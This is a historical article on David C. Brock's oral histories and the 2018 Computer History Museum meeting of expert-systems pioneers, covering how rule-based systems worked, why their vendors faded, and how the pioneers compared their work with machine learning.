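# David C. Brock's oral histories and workshops with expert-systems and AI pioneers

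## Brock, the museum and the recordings

David C. Brock is a historian of technology at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. In 2017 and 2018 he recorded some of the people who built expert systems, a kind of AI program that drew heavy commercial interest in the 1980s. An expert system applies knowledge taken from human specialists, usually written as if-then rules, to reach or suggest decisions in a narrow field such as the diagnosis of infections. Brock moderated a panel on these systems at the 2017 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In May 2018 he and Burton Grad, a veteran of the software business, moderated a two-day meeting of expert-systems pioneers at the museum. That year he also interviewed Peter Hart, one of the pioneers, in two parts.

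Historians already had the researchers' published papers and books about their programs, as well as a Charles Babbage Institute collection of interviews from 1979 to 1991 that includes Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan, Allen Newell and other AI researchers. But that collection is about computer science at Stanford University, and much of the history of expert systems took place in companies. "What you read in a book is what you read in a book," Grad told the participants when he opened the 2018 gathering. His opening remarks, in the Computer History Museum's *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2019), suggest that he was most interested in the business side and wanted the meeting to cover things that nobody had yet written down.

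The time left to record the pioneers was also limited. Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist often called the father of expert systems, was 82 at the time of the meeting. Doug Lenat, another participant, died five years later.

Brock came to this work from the history of microchips. He co-wrote a biography of Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel, and a documentary history of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. He told the 2018 meeting that he had joined the Computer History Museum at the beginning of 2016 to work on its software initiative. *Core 2017* (2017), an issue of the museum's magazine, lists him as director of the Center for Software History, which collects, preserves and interprets software and its history. He still directs the center, now called the Software History Center, and his page on the museum's website, *David C. Brock*, lists him as director of curatorial affairs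 and holder of the museum's Finnigan fellowship. The museum's oral history manager works with the director of curatorial affairs, so Brock is now involved in the whole interview programme.

### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules about the subject. The inference engine applies the rules to a case. Suppose that a garage has a very small system for cars that will not start, with two rules in its knowledge base:

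- Rule 1: IF the starter does not turn AND the headlights are dim, THEN the battery is flat.
- Rule 2: IF the battery is flat AND the alternator belt is broken, THEN the belt needs replacing before anyone charges the battery.

In logical notation, the rules are A ∧ B → C and C ∧ D → E, where ∧ means "and". The engine can chain them because the first rule's conclusion, C, is a condition of the second.

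The engine can work forward from the facts. A mechanic enters that the starter does not turn (A), the headlights are dim (B) and the belt is broken (D). The engine compares these facts with the IF part of each rule. Rule 2 does not apply yet because the system has no fact about the battery. Rule 1 applies, so the engine adds "the battery is flat" (C) to its list of facts. On the next pass, both conditions of rule 2 are met, and the engine adds E. No rule can then add another fact, so the engine stops.

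The engine can also work backward from a hypothesis. Here the mechanic starts by asking whether E is true. The engine finds rule 2, which ends in E and needs C and D. It takes C first and finds rule 1, which ends in C and needs A and B. No rule ends in A or B, so the engine asks the mechanic about them. If both are true, the engine has established C and goes on to ask about the belt. If the headlights are bright, rule 1 fails, and the engine drops the hypothesis without asking about the belt. Working backward suits a consultation because the program asks only for facts relevant to the current question. If the mechanic wants to know why the program is asking about the headlights, it can display rule 1.

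A real system might have hundreds or thousands of rules, and many systems also attached a measure of certainty to each conclusion. The division of labour was the same, though, so a company could take out the rules about cars and sell the rest as a shell, an expert-system tool for which the customer had to supply the subject knowledge.

### DENDRAL, MYCIN and the claim for knowledge

Two Stanford programs set the pattern for later expert systems. DENDRAL, begun in the mid-1960s, worked out the structure of chemical compounds from mass spectrograms, which record the fragments a molecule breaks into. It searched through the possible arrangements of a compound's atoms, using chemists' rules of thumb to narrow the search.

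MYCIN followed in the 1970s. A physician described a patient to the program, which diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment. It reasoned mainly backward, from possible diagnoses to the findings that would support them.

People disagree about whether DENDRAL or MYCIN was the first expert system. In his *Foreword* to a book on the MYCIN experiments, Allen Newell (1984) called MYCIN the "granddaddy" of the field, though he acknowledged that the Stanford laboratory behind both programs preferred to give DENDRAL that place. He reasoned that DENDRAL had grown out of research on scientific induction and still centred on a large search, whereas MYCIN was purely rule-based and worked in an area without a tidy scientific model. Newell, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, described himself as an outsider to the Stanford work and thought that an outsider's view might have some validity.

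This matters for the 2018 meeting because many of those present were insiders. Of the first five participants to introduce themselves, four (Reid Smith, Avron Barr, Denny Brown and Peter Friedland) came from Stanford, where they had been in or close to Feigenbaum's group. The fifth, Brad Allen, came from Carnegie Mellon.

In his 1977 paper *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum argued from DENDRAL and its successors that such programs owe their power much more to the knowledge they contain than to their method of reasoning. MYCIN is arguably the better illustration. Its search was so limited, Newell wrote, that one could view the program "purely as a body of knowledge". Its builders also made EMYCIN, a general version that other people could use for other tasks. The engine stayed much the same, and competence in a subject came from the rules users put in.

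If the claim is right, most of the work in building a system lies in getting the knowledge. This work, which people in the field called knowledge engineering, meant drawing out what a specialist knows and writing it in a form a program can use. It was slow and expensive. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named this knowledge acquisition bottleneck as one of two constraints on expert systems. The other was brittleness, the tendency of a program to fail on problems its builders had not foreseen. Lenat liked to tell of a program that diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles, a story retold in his Stanford Magazine obituary, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023). An inference engine matches conditions to rules, so it can make such a diagnosis unless someone has written a rule that cars do not catch diseases. Lenat spent some forty years on a remedy, the Cyc project, an attempt to give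 computers common sense.

Newell also worried that because AI progressed by building systems, it was too easy to move on to the next one before anybody had understood the last. That is one reason to record the people who built them. When a field grows very fast, its engineers learn a great deal but write down only the broadest lessons. Papers from the period are more likely to describe what a program did than how a team got rules from a reluctant specialist, or what happened when a customer tried to keep the rules up to date.

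### Panel, meeting and life interview

Brock used three formats, which bring out different things. A panel has an audience and limited time, so speakers tend to state and compare positions. The AAAI panel, for example, dealt with what expert systems might teach people working on machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples or experience. A panel is good for learning what veterans think their work amounted to, but it leaves little time for the details of a contract or a failed installation.

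At the 2018 pioneer meeting, six historians, one of them attending through a remote-controlled robot, questioned seventeen people from the field. Participants who had worked together or competed could prompt and correct one another. Only the two moderators, Grad and Brock, were allowed to interrupt a speaker, and Brock, who accepted the title of "ringmaster", kept a list of who wanted to speak next. Grad also asked the participants to explain what everyone in the room already knew, since later readers would not know it. The meeting was the fourteenth in a series on various branches of the software business that Grad had run with the Software Industry Special Interest Group, a volunteer body connected with the museum. Brock described his own part as "a supporting role", and the agenda seems to have been largely Grad's. It covered the period from the 1950s through the founding of the companies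 to what Grad called "the demise of the industry".

A life interview follows one person from childhood on. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Peter Hart, part 1* (2018) opens with Brock asking where and when Hart was born (Brooklyn, 1941). By the start of the museum's *Oral History of Peter Hart, part 2* (2018), three months later, they had reached Shakey, the mobile robot Hart helped build at the Stanford Research Institute. The rest of that session covers PROSPECTOR, Hart's expert system for mineral exploration, and the companies he worked for or founded. The first recording lasts more than two hours, according to the museum's catalogue (Computer History Museum, 2018). That gives an interviewer time to trace how one job led to the next and return to unclear answers, but no former colleague is present to dispute the account.

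The Computer History Museum transcribes and edits its interviews before posting them, and lets interviewees amend the text. As a result, the transcript and video may differ, according to the notice in the museum's *Oral History of Dave Cutler Part 1*, an interview with a software engineer outside the AI field.

### Who interviewed whom

Several companion interviews took place at the museum on 16 May 2018, the day after the meeting. Brock conducted only the one with Hart. The list below also includes two earlier interviews with Feigenbaum and a later one with Lenat.

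| Date | Recording | Interviewer or moderator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April and 2 May 2007 | Edward Feigenbaum | Donald Knuth |
| 20 and 27 June 2007 | Edward Feigenbaum | Nils Nilsson |
| 2017 | AAAI panel on expert systems | David C. Brock |
| 14 and 15 May 2018 | The 2018 pioneer meeting | Burton Grad and David C. Brock |
| 16 May 2018 | Peter Hart, part 1 | David C. Brock |
| 16 May 2018 | Brad Allen | Avron Barr |
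| 16 May 2018 | Peter Friedland | David Grier |
| 16 May 2018 | Brian McCune | Hansen Hsu |
| 16 May 2018 | Herb Schorr | Burton Grad |
| 14 August 2018 | Peter Hart, part 2 | David C. Brock |
| 10 and 11 February 2022 | Doug Lenat, parts 1 and 2 | David C. Brock |

Some of the interviewers had worked in the same industry as their subjects. Barr, who interviewed Allen, had helped start Teknowledge, one of the first expert-systems companies, and had consulted for most of the others. Allen had helped build a shell at a rival firm, Inference. Grad had spent twenty years at IBM, where Schorr had also worked. An interviewer with this background can catch technical errors, but may not ask about things that both people take for granted. Grier and Hsu were historians. Hsu's questions in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Brian McCune* (2018) begin with McCune's parents and school essays,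 and go on to the founding and sale of his company, Advanced Decision Systems.

Brock's recorded exchanges with Feigenbaum come from the panel and the meeting. Feigenbaum's life is covered instead in the 2007 interviews by two Stanford colleagues, the AI researcher Nilsson and Knuth, a computer scientist known for his work on algorithms. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), Feigenbaum tells Nilsson about a class in January 1956 at which his teacher, Herbert Simon, announced that he and Newell had invented "a thinking machine" over Christmas. This was the Logic Theorist, an early program for proving theorems. When the students asked what he meant by a machine, Simon handed out the manual for an IBM 701 computer. Feigenbaum read it through the night and had decided on his career by dawn.

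In his conversation with Knuth, the Computer History Museum's *Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), Feigenbaum tells a story that relates more directly to expert systems. Before a trip to the Soviet Union, he hired a graduate student to teach him Russian. The student taught him the rules of grammar, because that was what the student knew, and Feigenbaum arrived able to "say nothing perfectly". He offered this as a lesson for AI researchers about relying on rules alone. The story is odd coming from the man who did most to promote rule-based programs, though his claim was always about knowledge, and the rules a specialist can recite may be only part of that.

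The two interviews also show how much a memory can shift with the occasion. In the spring, Feigenbaum told Knuth that other scientists of his own generation credited the book *Microbe Hunters* with drawing them to science, but that for him it had been *Scientific American*. In June he told Nilsson that *Microbe Hunters* was the one book that had "really, really sucked me into science". Which was the greater influence matters little, but he gave the two accounts within about three months, and the participants of 2018 were recalling business decisions from thirty years before.

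Brock's interview with Lenat is his other confirmed long interview with an expert-systems pioneer. The Computer History Museum's catalogue entries, *Lenat, Doug oral history part 1 of 2* (2022) and *Lenat, Doug oral history part 2 of 2* (2022), place it in Austin, Texas, on two consecutive days about eighteen months before Lenat's death.

### The release of June 2020

The museum released the meeting records and companion interviews on 25 June 2020, two years after the event. In *CHM Releases New Recordings and Personal Stories with AI Expert Systems Pioneers*, Brock and Petrozzi (2020) wrote that the reason was the state of AI at the time. From the 1970s until the 1990s, expert systems had seemed about to change society much as machine learning seemed to be in 2020, although the two approaches were very different. They wrote that the recordings would add history to a public conversation that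 had little of it. Their phrase "today's AI" refers to the machine learning of 2020, before chatbots came into general use.

Brock and Petrozzi also defended the technology itself, pointing out that many expert systems were still used in maintenance and repair and in automated customer support, where few people would now think of them as AI. Although the meeting was also concerned with why the companies failed, a technique can survive inside ordinary software after the firms that sold it have gone.

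The announcement may not be an accurate guide to the collection. Its text names Schorr, Allen, Friedland and Alain Rappaport of Neuron Data as people the museum interviewed after the meeting, but the list further down the page omits Rappaport and adds McCune and Hart. The list also gives Fishers Island, New York, as the location of the second Hart interview, while the transcript's title page gives Mountain View.

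## The 2018 meeting on why expert-system companies faded

The 2018 pioneer meeting had eight sessions over two days. After the introductions, the participants discussed early AI research and the science of expert systems. They then spent most of three sessions on the companies. The last three sessions were on applications, the decline of the business and machine learning. Grad gave each founder about ten minutes to explain what opportunity the company had seen, what technology it used and how it planned to make money. Most took longer, and by the second morning the meeting was an hour and a half behind schedule.

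Brock mainly managed the queue of speakers and asked short factual questions, such as whether IntelliCorp sold its software shrink-wrapped. According to the Computer History Museum's transcript of session 3, he also asked whether everyone agreed that the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let universities own inventions made with federal money, explained when the companies appeared. Grad said no, because some of them dated from 1978 and 1979. Mark Fox, a founder of Carnegie Group, said that university code was unusable in a product anyway, but Friedland said that the act had been extremely important to his own company.

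Grad was less restrained. He had consulted for software companies for thirty years, and he wanted to know why nobody in the room had built a company like Oracle. He suggested that the founders were too academic, had hired poor managers, or had never had a market, and admitted that he was "throwing things out to get you mad". This got people to disagree openly. He also had a checklist in the notes Feigenbaum had given him, which drew on a 1993 lecture, "Tiger in a Cage", about why expert systems were going nowhere. Some of Feigenbaum's explanations therefore date from soon after the events and rely less on hindsight than those first raised in 2018.

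### Three companies and their figures

IntelliCorp's figures are the most reliable, because Friedland had brought company papers. He, Feigenbaum and two Stanford biologists founded the company in 1979 as IntelliGenetics, to sell software for molecular biology. They asked investors for $1 million and got $2 million. The company went public in 1983 and raised about $7 million, mostly from people who wanted to invest in biotechnology.

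When the boom in expert systems began, IntelliCorp's revenue rose from a little over $2 million in 1984 to about $9 million in 1985, and it peaked at about $20 million a couple of years later. A second share offering raised a little over $22 million. The main product was a shell called the Knowledge Engineering Environment (KEE). Customers also paid for custom systems, and 3M, for example, wanted one to advise on adhesives. Sales turned down in about 1992, and IntelliCorp then relied mainly on services until it closed in 2001 or 2002. Friedland had left for NASA in 1987 and knew the company's later years only as a shareholder.

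Feigenbaum regretted that IntelliCorp never used its cash to buy a different kind of business. Symantec, which Gary Hendrix had founded to let people query databases in ordinary English, bought Norton Utilities and grew into a large security company. Feigenbaum said that at IntelliCorp, which was full of AI specialists and biologists, the idea "didn't even enter our mind".

Inference, a rival in Los Angeles, started faster. Its shell, ART, ran on Lisp machines, workstations that were built for the AI language Lisp and could cost $100,000 each. Inference launched ART in 1984 and within a few months was taking in about $1 million a month. By about 1988, customers were tired of paying for Lisp machines and trying to connect them to mainframes. NASA's Johnson Space Center found ART useful but did not want to spend any more on it, so its staff wrote an equivalent called CLIPS and released the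 code. Instead of suing, Inference used the code to build a new shell for ordinary computers. Allen later moved the company into customer-support software that looked up similar past cases.

Lenat's Cycorp grew out of MCC, a research consortium that about twenty American companies set up in Austin. The Cyc project received $40 million to $50 million there over ten years. Lenat spun it off as a separate company at the end of 1994 and still owned about 90 percent of it in 2018. In the Computer History Museum's transcript of session 5, he says that Cycorp never sought outside investment or went into debt. Until about 2012, most of its money came from military and intelligence research agencies, and after that from companies, including Accenture and the Cleveland Clinic. Cycorp had 65 employees, most of them with doctorates in philosophy. Lenat had found philosophers cheaper to hire and keep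 than computer scientists, and easier to train in Cyc's logical language.

Lenat also chose contracts that would pay for knowledge Cyc needed anyway. A hospital application, for example, required the rule that pressure builds upstream of a pinch in a pipe, which would also apply to oil wells. Cycorp survived by staying small. It had taken in about $150 million since leaving MCC, or roughly $6 million a year, less than a third of what its rivals earned at their peaks. Lenat was still running the company, though, and said that his more successful clients preferred not to be named.

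Grad noticed that the founders kept reporting revenues to him in the same range. The figures below for Teknowledge, Carnegie Group and Advanced Decision Systems come from the Computer History Museum's transcript of session 4.

| Company | Speaker | Highest annual revenue | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliCorp | Peter Friedland | about $20 million | Closed in 2001 or 2002 |
| Inference | Brad Allen | $20 million to $30 million | Sold to eGain in 2000 |
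| Teknowledge | Denny Brown | about $25 million | Merged with American Cimflex in 1989 |
| Carnegie Group | Mark Fox | over $30 million | Sold in 1998 for about $15 million |
| Advanced Decision Systems | Brian McCune | a little over $20 million | Sold in 1991 for about $10 million |
| Cycorp | Doug Lenat | none given | Still in business in 2018 |

Haigh was surprised that these companies had real customers. He had expected to hear about start-ups that used up their venture capital without ever having a proper business. He suggested that the companies had set out to sell an engine useful in many fields, as database companies did, but had mostly become service companies for particular fields. He asked the founders whether they agreed.

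### The argument over the decline

Friedland's first explanation was that few companies backed by venture capital last long in any field. In the Computer History Museum's transcript of session 7, Grad replies that he disagrees "violently", because many database companies had disappeared too, yet the database market had become enormous and the expert-systems market had not. The comparison is also a good test of the other explanations, since Oracle and its competitors grew in the same years, and a handicap they shared with expert-system companies cannot account for the difference.

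Weak chief executives are a poor explanation for why expert-system companies faded. Feigenbaum said that AI had been too obscure in the early 1980s to attract the best managers, an idea he had recently heard from a businessman. IntelliCorp went through five chief executives. At a later company of Friedland's, the chief executive spent $1 million on a sign visible from the freeway. But Haigh pointed out that somebody would have become a billionaire from databases even if Oracle's Larry Ellison had not. Allen thought the cause ran partly the other way, since good managers go where there is money to make. He also rejected Grad's suggestion that academics make poor founders, because people with the same background had done very well in networking and databases.

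Brown blamed the lack of a common standard. Database companies had SQL, a shared language for queries, while every expert-system shell had its own way of writing knowledge. McCune and Herb Schorr, who had set up IBM's AI programme, replied that standards come after success. Grier searched online during the discussion and found standards for expert systems dating from 1995, which nobody who answered him had heard of.

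Paul Harmon argued that there had never been much of a market. He said that in thirty years companies had not come asking for expert systems, except in a few cases where they really needed one. Grad asked the others whether they agreed. Friedland and Lenat both said no, and Lenat doubted that anyone present would. Friedland thought a market had existed but none of the companies had worked out how to enter it. It counts in Harmon's favour that he had written a newsletter on the industry for ten years and had no failed company of his own to explain. Software Memories' *AI memories*, by a writer who dealt with AI vendors in the 1980s, likewise describes a business that never grew very large but attracted undue attention.

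Allen said the federal government was "throwing tons of money" at AI, partly out of fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which gave the companies a false picture of demand. Inference's million dollars a month, Allen said, came from early adopters who wanted to find out what the technology could do. Once they knew, they decided that it was too expensive or that they would do it themselves. Friedland had similarly said in session 4 that large customers no longer wanted to depend on a "dinky little company" once a system became important to them.

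Colin Garvey, one of the historians, asked whether optimism and demand had fallen when Japan stopped looking like a threat. Grad then asked whether government funding had dried up for the same reason, and Feigenbaum said it had not. He said DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had used the Japanese project as an excuse to continue AI funding that went back to the 1960s. His answer is compatible with Allen's point about misleading early sales, since research grants could continue after customers stopped buying shells.

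Lenat thought the tools had been too hard to use. He had been on Inference's advisory board and loved ART, but the first thing customers did was turn off its advanced features because they did not understand them. Friedland agreed that people had bought KEE "like chocolate candy bars" without the skilled staff to use it. He compared it with SAP's business software, whose customers might spend three or four times the software's price on installing it. Grad said that if that was the answer, any of them could have built a company on it, and none had.

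Feigenbaum raised a deeper difficulty. In 1987 he had asked the head of Fujitsu Laboratories, an AI enthusiast, what message to take back to Americans about expert systems, and was told, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Yet in session 3 Feigenbaum had called it a "myth" that experts' knowledge is hard to elicit, provided one has a good knowledge engineer.

The two statements are compatible if good knowledge engineers were rare, and Haigh proposed something close to this. He said the companies had built software "designed by geniuses to be used by geniuses". There were few people like Feigenbaum or Hart, and a system's value came largely from their work, so the companies were really in a service business that could not grow quickly. Brown confirmed that Teknowledge had needed Stanford graduates with master's degrees in AI to build its successful applications.

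Reid Smith, of the oilfield company Schlumberger, took this further, arguing that if the power of an expert system lies in its knowledge, a company that sells shells is selling the less valuable part. Feigenbaum agreed: "We were selling reasoning, not answers." This explanation applies his own 1977 principle to the companies he helped found, and it passes the database test better than the others. A database company could sell the same program to thousands of customers who already had data to put in it, whereas a customer who bought a shell still had to get the knowledge out of its specialists.

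Even a good system might never be used outside the research department that had ordered it. IntelliCorp tried to sell KEE to the department that ran Shell's business computers. According to Feigenbaum, the manager there asked if he was kidding, because it had been hard enough to get permission for the software they already had, and now somebody wanted to add Lisp. Such managers feared losing their jobs if anything failed. Participants hardly discussed this explanation, because Grad was about to close the session and nobody from a corporate computing department was there to respond.

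In a 2024 column for *Communications of the ACM*, "How the AI Boom Went Bust", Haigh attributed the AI winter of the late 1980s to the collapse of a bubble of hype. This explanation is closer to Allen's than to Haigh's own earlier point about scaling. It fits Inference well, but Hart blamed the 1990 recession for the end of his company, Syntelligence, and explicitly ruled out hype.

### What the systems cost and saved

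Acquiring the knowledge was a continuing expense. Harmon said that a knowledge base would be out of date within a year or two because human experts keep learning. The computer maker DEC used an expert system to work out which components each customer's order needed. Because DEC's products kept changing, Feigenbaum said, maintaining the system cost $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. He did not say how much the system saved, so the figure shows that upkeep was a serious burden but not that the system was a bad investment. Friedland thought that knowledge held by a single irreplaceable person might age more slowly.

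McCune said that customers wanted a system to pay for itself within a year, and doubted that the industry had ever learned to calculate that return for them. Brown answered with the example of a system that Teknowledge had built for GMAC, the finance arm of General Motors. GMAC lent money to car dealers, and only two of its employees knew how to spot fraud or mismanagement in a dealer's books. Shortly before the test version was ready, a dealer went bankrupt and cost GMAC $8 million. GMAC then ran the program on the dealer's earlier books, and it detected the problem in those from about a year before the bankruptcy.

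Brown liked to say that the system had returned twice its cost eight months before anyone deployed it. But GMAC had already lost the $8 million, so the return was money the system could have saved. He also mentioned a system for Procter & Gamble that, according to an audit, had returned twice its cost in two years. That is better evidence, though he was not supposed to talk about it and gave few details.

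The largest claim was McCune's own. He had built a signal-analysis system for the military for $1 million, and five years later an official three levels above his client thanked him for saving $500 million. McCune could not say much about what the system did, so historians have no way to check the saving, but the official did order more work, and McCune built two more systems. If the figure is even roughly right, the people who built the system received only about 0.2 percent of what it saved.

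### Rules inside ordinary software

Feigenbaum insisted that the technology had survived. He recalled that at the afternoon coffee break of a tutorial he gave in the mid-1980s, some Oracle employees told him they could put the same thing inside their own product, and he added that "they probably did." Friedland then searched an app store and stopped counting at 400 programs labelled as assistants, though these may not have used expert-system technology.

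Fox had given a better example in his introduction on the first day, according to the Computer History Museum's transcript of session 1. In the early 1980s he designed a system for Westinghouse to diagnose faults in steam turbines and generators. It had since grown to more than 15,000 rules, and he said Siemens was still using it to monitor over 2,000 machines.

Harmon said that some of the old vendors, after years of looking for something to sell, turned to "business rules", which put a company's existing procedures into a form that an inference engine can apply. He had heard that the bank Wells Fargo had 300 people working on such rules. This knowledge was easy to capture because it was already in a rulebook, so vendors did not have to interview an expert. There was a lasting market for inference engines once customers could avoid the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, which supports Feigenbaum's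 view that this bottleneck had held expert systems back.

### Errors and missing witnesses

Friedland called Michael Boskin, a director of one of his later companies, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, but Boskin has never won the prize. He chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President George H. W. Bush.

Friedland also said that PeopleSoft had paid close to $1 billion for Red Pepper, a scheduling-software company founded by Monte Zweben, and that a market crash later reduced Zweben's fortune to a few hundred million. Zweben had given no price on the first day and was absent on the second. He said he had sold Red Pepper and worked at PeopleSoft before starting another company, Blue Martini, in 1998. If Friedland meant the crash of 2000, he may have mixed up the two companies. The price needs to be confirmed by a source from the time of the sale. Friedland supplied many of the meeting's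 figures, and those he read from IntelliCorp's papers deserve more trust than those he remembered.

The transcripts also introduce errors. Smith says he studied at Stanford under "Bruce McKenna", apparently Bruce Buchanan, and KEE appears as "KEY". Other errors could mislead a reader who does not know the field. In session 5, Lenat seems to say that Cyc has "about 25" hand-entered rules, but elsewhere in the session he says it has 25 million. In session 4, Grier and Lenat discuss Sematech, a consortium of chip makers, but the transcript mostly has "Symantec", the name of Hendrix's software company. It is safer to check names and numbers against the video before quoting them.

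The cover of the session 7 transcript is dated 14 May 2018, but the Computer History Museum's catalogue correctly has 15 May, and speakers in the session refer to the first day as "yesterday". The session 5 transcript has the same mistake. The transcript and catalogue both list Hart as a participant in session 7, although Grad says during the session that Hart will not be coming back. The session 8 transcript still lists him, but the catalogue does not. His absence mattered because he was the participant who could best have argued that the recession was to blame.

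Some companies had no representative at the meeting. When Harmon suggested adding Gold Hill, another vendor, Grad said that nobody was there to represent it, "so they're gone". Aion, which sold shells for mainframes, was a more serious loss. Its co-founder Harry Reinstein had died, so Grad read out notes on the company. According to the notes, Aion merged with AI Corporation to form Trinzic, which sold for $240 million, far more than any price in the table above. While the business was still going, Reinstein spoke at a round table on the state of the expert-systems market. White (1989), in *Artificial Intelligence Markets*, lists him and Patrick Perez of Neuron Data as the industry speakers, so historians may be able to recover some of his views from that event.

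The most important people missing from the meeting were the customers and the specialists whose knowledge went into the systems. Smith and Schorr came from large companies that used expert systems, but both had run AI work there. Nobody from GMAC was there to say whether its two fraud experts found the program useful, or what it was like for them to explain their work to a knowledge engineer. The Shell manager who did not want Lisp on Shell's computers appears only in a story told by a founder of the company trying to sell it.

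## The 2017 panel and the 2018 closing session on machine learning

Brock recorded expert-systems pioneers comparing their work with machine learning at the AAAI panel in San Francisco in 2017, and again in the last session of the 2018 pioneer meeting. The panel's starting point was "The Great A.I. Awakening", a recent *New York Times Magazine* article. In its description of the panel, AAAI (2017) objected that talk of an awakening overlooked earlier ones. From about 1970 to 1993, expert systems had captivated researchers and the public just as neural networks did in 2017. Newell had written in 1985 that expert systems were without doubt the field's major advance of the past decade, and *Computerworld* had described society as on the brink of a "massive application of artificial intelligence".

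All four speakers were former presidents of AAAI who had worked on expert systems. Feigenbaum and Bruce Buchanan had led the DENDRAL work at Stanford. Randall Davis had written a program there that helped physicians correct MYCIN's rules. Eric Horvitz, of Microsoft, had built medical systems that reasoned with probabilities, which put him closest to machine learning. The description does not include the speakers' arguments, and VideoLectures' *AI History* (2017) has the recording but no transcript.

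Brock turned the panel into an article, *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings* (2018), which opened the autumn issue of *AI Magazine*. According to its abstract, the experience of the expert-systems community prefigured much of the current enthusiasm for machine learning. Brock argued mainly that AI researchers could learn from how their predecessors had grappled with "intelligibility and instrumentality" in the study of intelligence. Presumably, intelligibility means that people can follow how a system reaches its results, and instrumentality means that the system works as a tool. MYCIN's builders wanted both, but people who use a trained network often have to settle for a tool that works.

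Stephanie Dick, the historian who attended the 2018 meeting by robot, cited the article in *Artificial Intelligence* (Dick 2019). She used it and three other works to support the statement that expert-systems researchers thought intelligence depended on what experts know and not just on how they think. Her essay also discusses intelligibility, but she cites other people for that. She thought researchers had largely given up human intelligence as their model, and with it some of their interest in explanation.

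### Gold bars and gold dust

Grad opened the last session of the 2018 meeting by asking whether anyone still used the term "expert system". Feigenbaum said that people had moved to "knowledge-based system" between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, and that this name stuck. The change was less clear in the paper titles from the early conferences on deployed AI applications, which Senator (2026) reviewed in *Implications for AI Research*. "Knowledge" was more common than "expert" in the titles of 1992 and 1993, but over the next three years "expert" was ahead again, by ten papers to four. Smith, who had been on that conference's programme committee for 30 years, said authors now rarely discussed expert-system methods because everyone used them, just as nobody mentioned writing a program in Fortran.

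Feigenbaum said expert systems and machine learning differed in "granularity". When his group went to a doctor for knowledge, it wanted a gold bar, with the doctor's expertise and rules of good judgment "all packaged together". Machine learning instead needed 100,000 grains of gold dust.

His example of a gold bar was a system for diagnosing lung disease. According to the Computer History Museum's transcript, it had about 400 rules, and its builders had looked at about 215 cases. Grad remarked that this was a small sample, and Friedland told him he was missing the point. The diagnoses alone would not have been enough, but the builders also had the doctor's explanation of why each patient had one syndrome and not another.

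An explanation can replace many examples. Suppose a patient's record contains 30 measurements and the label "obstructive lung disease". A learning program has to compare the record with many others to find out which measurements matter. If a doctor adds that the lungs are overinflated and air leaves them too slowly, that explanation supplies most of a rule for diagnosing the disease.

Feigenbaum's example of gold dust was a paper in *Nature* on skin disease. He recalled that the system had learned from labelled pictures and could diagnose a phone photograph of a lesion better than doctors. He was probably thinking of a 2017 paper by Andre Esteva and colleagues, but their network only performed about as well as the 21 dermatologists they tested. They trained it on roughly 129,000 images, about 600 times the number of lung cases. The images had labels such as melanoma but no explanations.

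Some specialists can't explain how they do their work. Denny Brown described one case, people who learn to tell male chicks from female ones. The newcomer guesses, an experienced sorter says whether the guess is right, and eventually the newcomer can do it too. A knowledge engineer would learn very little from interviewing either of them, but a neural network can learn from the same right-or-wrong answers.

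In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh wrote that Feigenbaum still insisted a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a professional's judgment. The first release of DEC's configuration system, which had 480 rules, fits that claim, but by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules.

Brock and Petrozzi used the gold remark to summarize the session when the museum released the recordings in 2020. They left out Friedland's explanation, without which the comparison seems to be only about quantity. They also cited page 23 of the transcript for the remark, which is on page 11. Somebody may have copied the wrong number from the footer, which reads "Page 11 of 23". On page 23, Feigenbaum makes a different point, that intelligence is knowledge nearly "all the way down", with a little logic at the bottom.

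### Why learning came later

Grad asked whether, in the 1970s or 1980s, the pioneers could have had a program work out the rules from records of experts' decisions and their outcomes. Feigenbaum said he didn't know, because nobody had a proper theory of why neural networks with many layers work. Smith thought the problem was data. He had never had enough labelled examples in his own projects. He asked Feigenbaum, who had seen more applications, whether he ever had, and Feigenbaum said no.

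Smith then listed what had changed. Graphics processors had raised computing power by four orders of magnitude, specialised machines had raised it further, and storage had grown. The internet had made thousands of examples of almost everything available. Programmers could also share their code instead of starting from scratch. Feigenbaum cited translation, which he said needed about a million examples. Google had found them in bilingual documents, including Canada's official papers in English and French.

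These reasons are sound, but some learning was practical earlier than Smith's list suggests. Herb Schorr pointed out that IBM had worked on the Canadian documents in the late 1980s. Allen remembered a company, Hecht-Nielsen, selling neural networks to financial firms at about the same time. At NASA, Peter Cheeseman's program AutoClass sorted unlabeled infrared objects in the sky into classes by working out which grouping was most probable. Friedland said astronomers preferred its classes to their own and published a new catalogue.

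The pioneers blamed missing data and slow computers, which were real obstacles, but nobody at the session mentioned that AI researchers had also held the work back by mostly abandoning neural networks. Haigh noted in Communications of the ACM that the major AI textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s dealt only with symbolic AI, and that Elaine Rich, in her 1983 textbook, dismissed networks in two sentences because none had met with any success. In another column for the same magazine, he added that AI's move towards probability did not at first come from neural networks, whose revival went on under the name of machine learning.

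### The case for hybrids

Allen argued that machine learning had done best at perception, such as recognising images and speech, and that people who wanted a system to reason as well had to go back to the methods of symbolic AI. He expected progress from hybrids of the two, and most of those who spoke on the question agreed.

His main example was AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. AlphaGo used trained networks to suggest promising moves and to judge who was winning. A human-written search procedure looked ahead through possible replies. Friedland called the result a victory for knowledge combined with machine learning.

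AlphaGo is a hybrid, but it isn't much like an expert system. The original version learned partly from the games of human players. A later version, as Allen mentioned, learned from scratch by playing against itself. People wrote MYCIN's knowledge, and its search hardly mattered, whereas in the later AlphaGo they wrote the search and the rules of the game, and the program learned how to play well. If power comes from knowledge, as Feigenbaum had argued since 1977, then most of AlphaGo's power came from the part it learned.

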